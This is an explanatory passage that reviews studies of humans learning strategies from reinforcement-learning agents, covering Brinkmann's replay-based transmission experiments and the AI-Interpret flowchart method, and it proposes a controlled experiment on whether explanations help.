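The researchers set up 30 populations, each with five generations of eight players. In half of the populations, three of the first-generation players were reinforcement-learning agents that had found the better strategy. The other half had only human players. From the second generation on, people saw the average scores of five players from the previous generation and chose one to learn from. They watched a replay of that player's moves, repeated them, and then tried the same network themselves. Afterwards they solved new networks, where they could not reuse a memorised route.

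Of the 600 people in the human-only populations, one discovered the better strategy, and four others learned it from that person. People learned it in all 15 populations that had started with agents, and kept it to the last generation in nine of them. In the second generation, 90% of players chose to learn from an agent, although nobody told them which players were machines. The advantage over the human-only populations fell from 405 points in the second generation to 229 in the last, but remained statistically significant.

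The human-only populations had the same practice and could also learn from one another, so contact with the agents' play must have caused the difference. The participants learned without any explanation. Players wrote down their strategies, but the researchers did not pass these notes on. About 30% to 50% of people in each later generation of the mixed populations wrote that they deliberately accepted losses, so they had evidently worked out the principle from the replays.

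This strategy was fairly easy to learn once someone had seen it. In pilot experiments, people could not learn and pass on strategies that needed long, precise sequences of actions. Brinkmann and colleagues suggest that more explainable AI could help in such cases, but they did not test this.

### Turning an agent's strategy into a flowchart

Skirzyński, Becker and Lieder (2020), in *Automatic discovery of interpretable planning strategies*, tested the effect of giving people a readable version of an agent's strategy. The strategy covered which facts to look up before a decision and when to stop. They scored such strategies by the expected value of the final choice minus the expected cost of reaching it.

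Suppose a traveller has to take one of two roads, each equally likely to be worth 10 or −10, and each check of a road's value deducts 1 from the total. Choosing blindly gives an expected total of 0. Checking both roads and taking the better one gives 5 − 2 = 3. Checking one road, taking it if it is good and otherwise taking the other, gives 5 − 1 = 4. This last strategy is the best because a second check would never improve the traveller's choice. In more complicated problems, reinforcement learning can find a good strategy, but the resulting policy is hard for people to read.

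Their algorithm, AI-Interpret, starts with a record of what the agent looked up and the information it had at the time. It describes each decision by a list of true-or-false features and groups similar decisions. It then looks for a logical rule, no longer than a set limit, that matches the agent's choices and earns a required share of the expected reward. If no rule that short can describe all the groups, the algorithm finds the largest set of groups that one can describe. The researchers put the rule into ordinary language as a flowchart. For the two roads, a traveller following it would check one road, take it if it is good, and otherwise take the other without checking.

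In three large online experiments, each with a different kind of decision problem, the flowcharts significantly improved people's planning. In a fourth experiment, flowcharts worked significantly better than training in which people received feedback on their performance and, after a mistake, learned what the right decision would have been.

The fourth comparison is especially relevant to Go, because professionals also study by choosing a move and then checking which move the program rates highest. It suggests that people can sometimes learn more from a clear rule than from corrections. But the decisions in these experiments were much simpler than choosing a Go move, and the participants were not experts, so the results don't show that the strategies were new to experts.

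A flowchart also gives people instructions, but not necessarily the reasons for them. The traveller could follow the rule perfectly without understanding why a second check is useless, and might then keep following it when the roads had different prices. People's success with the flowchart doesn't show that it represents the agent faithfully, since AI-Interpret may leave out decisions that don't fit a simple rule.

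### Separating the explanation from the moves

When people improve after exposure to an agent, an explanation is not necessarily the cause. Go players improved after studying programs without explanations of their moves, and Brinkmann's participants learned from replays alone. If the researchers had added a written explanation to every replay, they might have credited the explanations with progress that people would have made anyway.

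A controlled experiment could separate what people learn by watching an agent from what they learn from an explanation of its strategy. Two groups would watch the same replays, and one would also receive an explanation, before both solved new problems. If the group with the explanation did better, the explanation must have helped. A third group could watch the replays and receive an equally clear explanation that recommends the same moves but gives reasons known to be false of the agent. If this group did as well as the group given the original explanation, the benefit would not depend on whether the explanation was faithful to the agent.

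The strategies that people failed to pass on in Brinkmann's pilot experiments would be a good place to start, because people did not learn them from replays alone.
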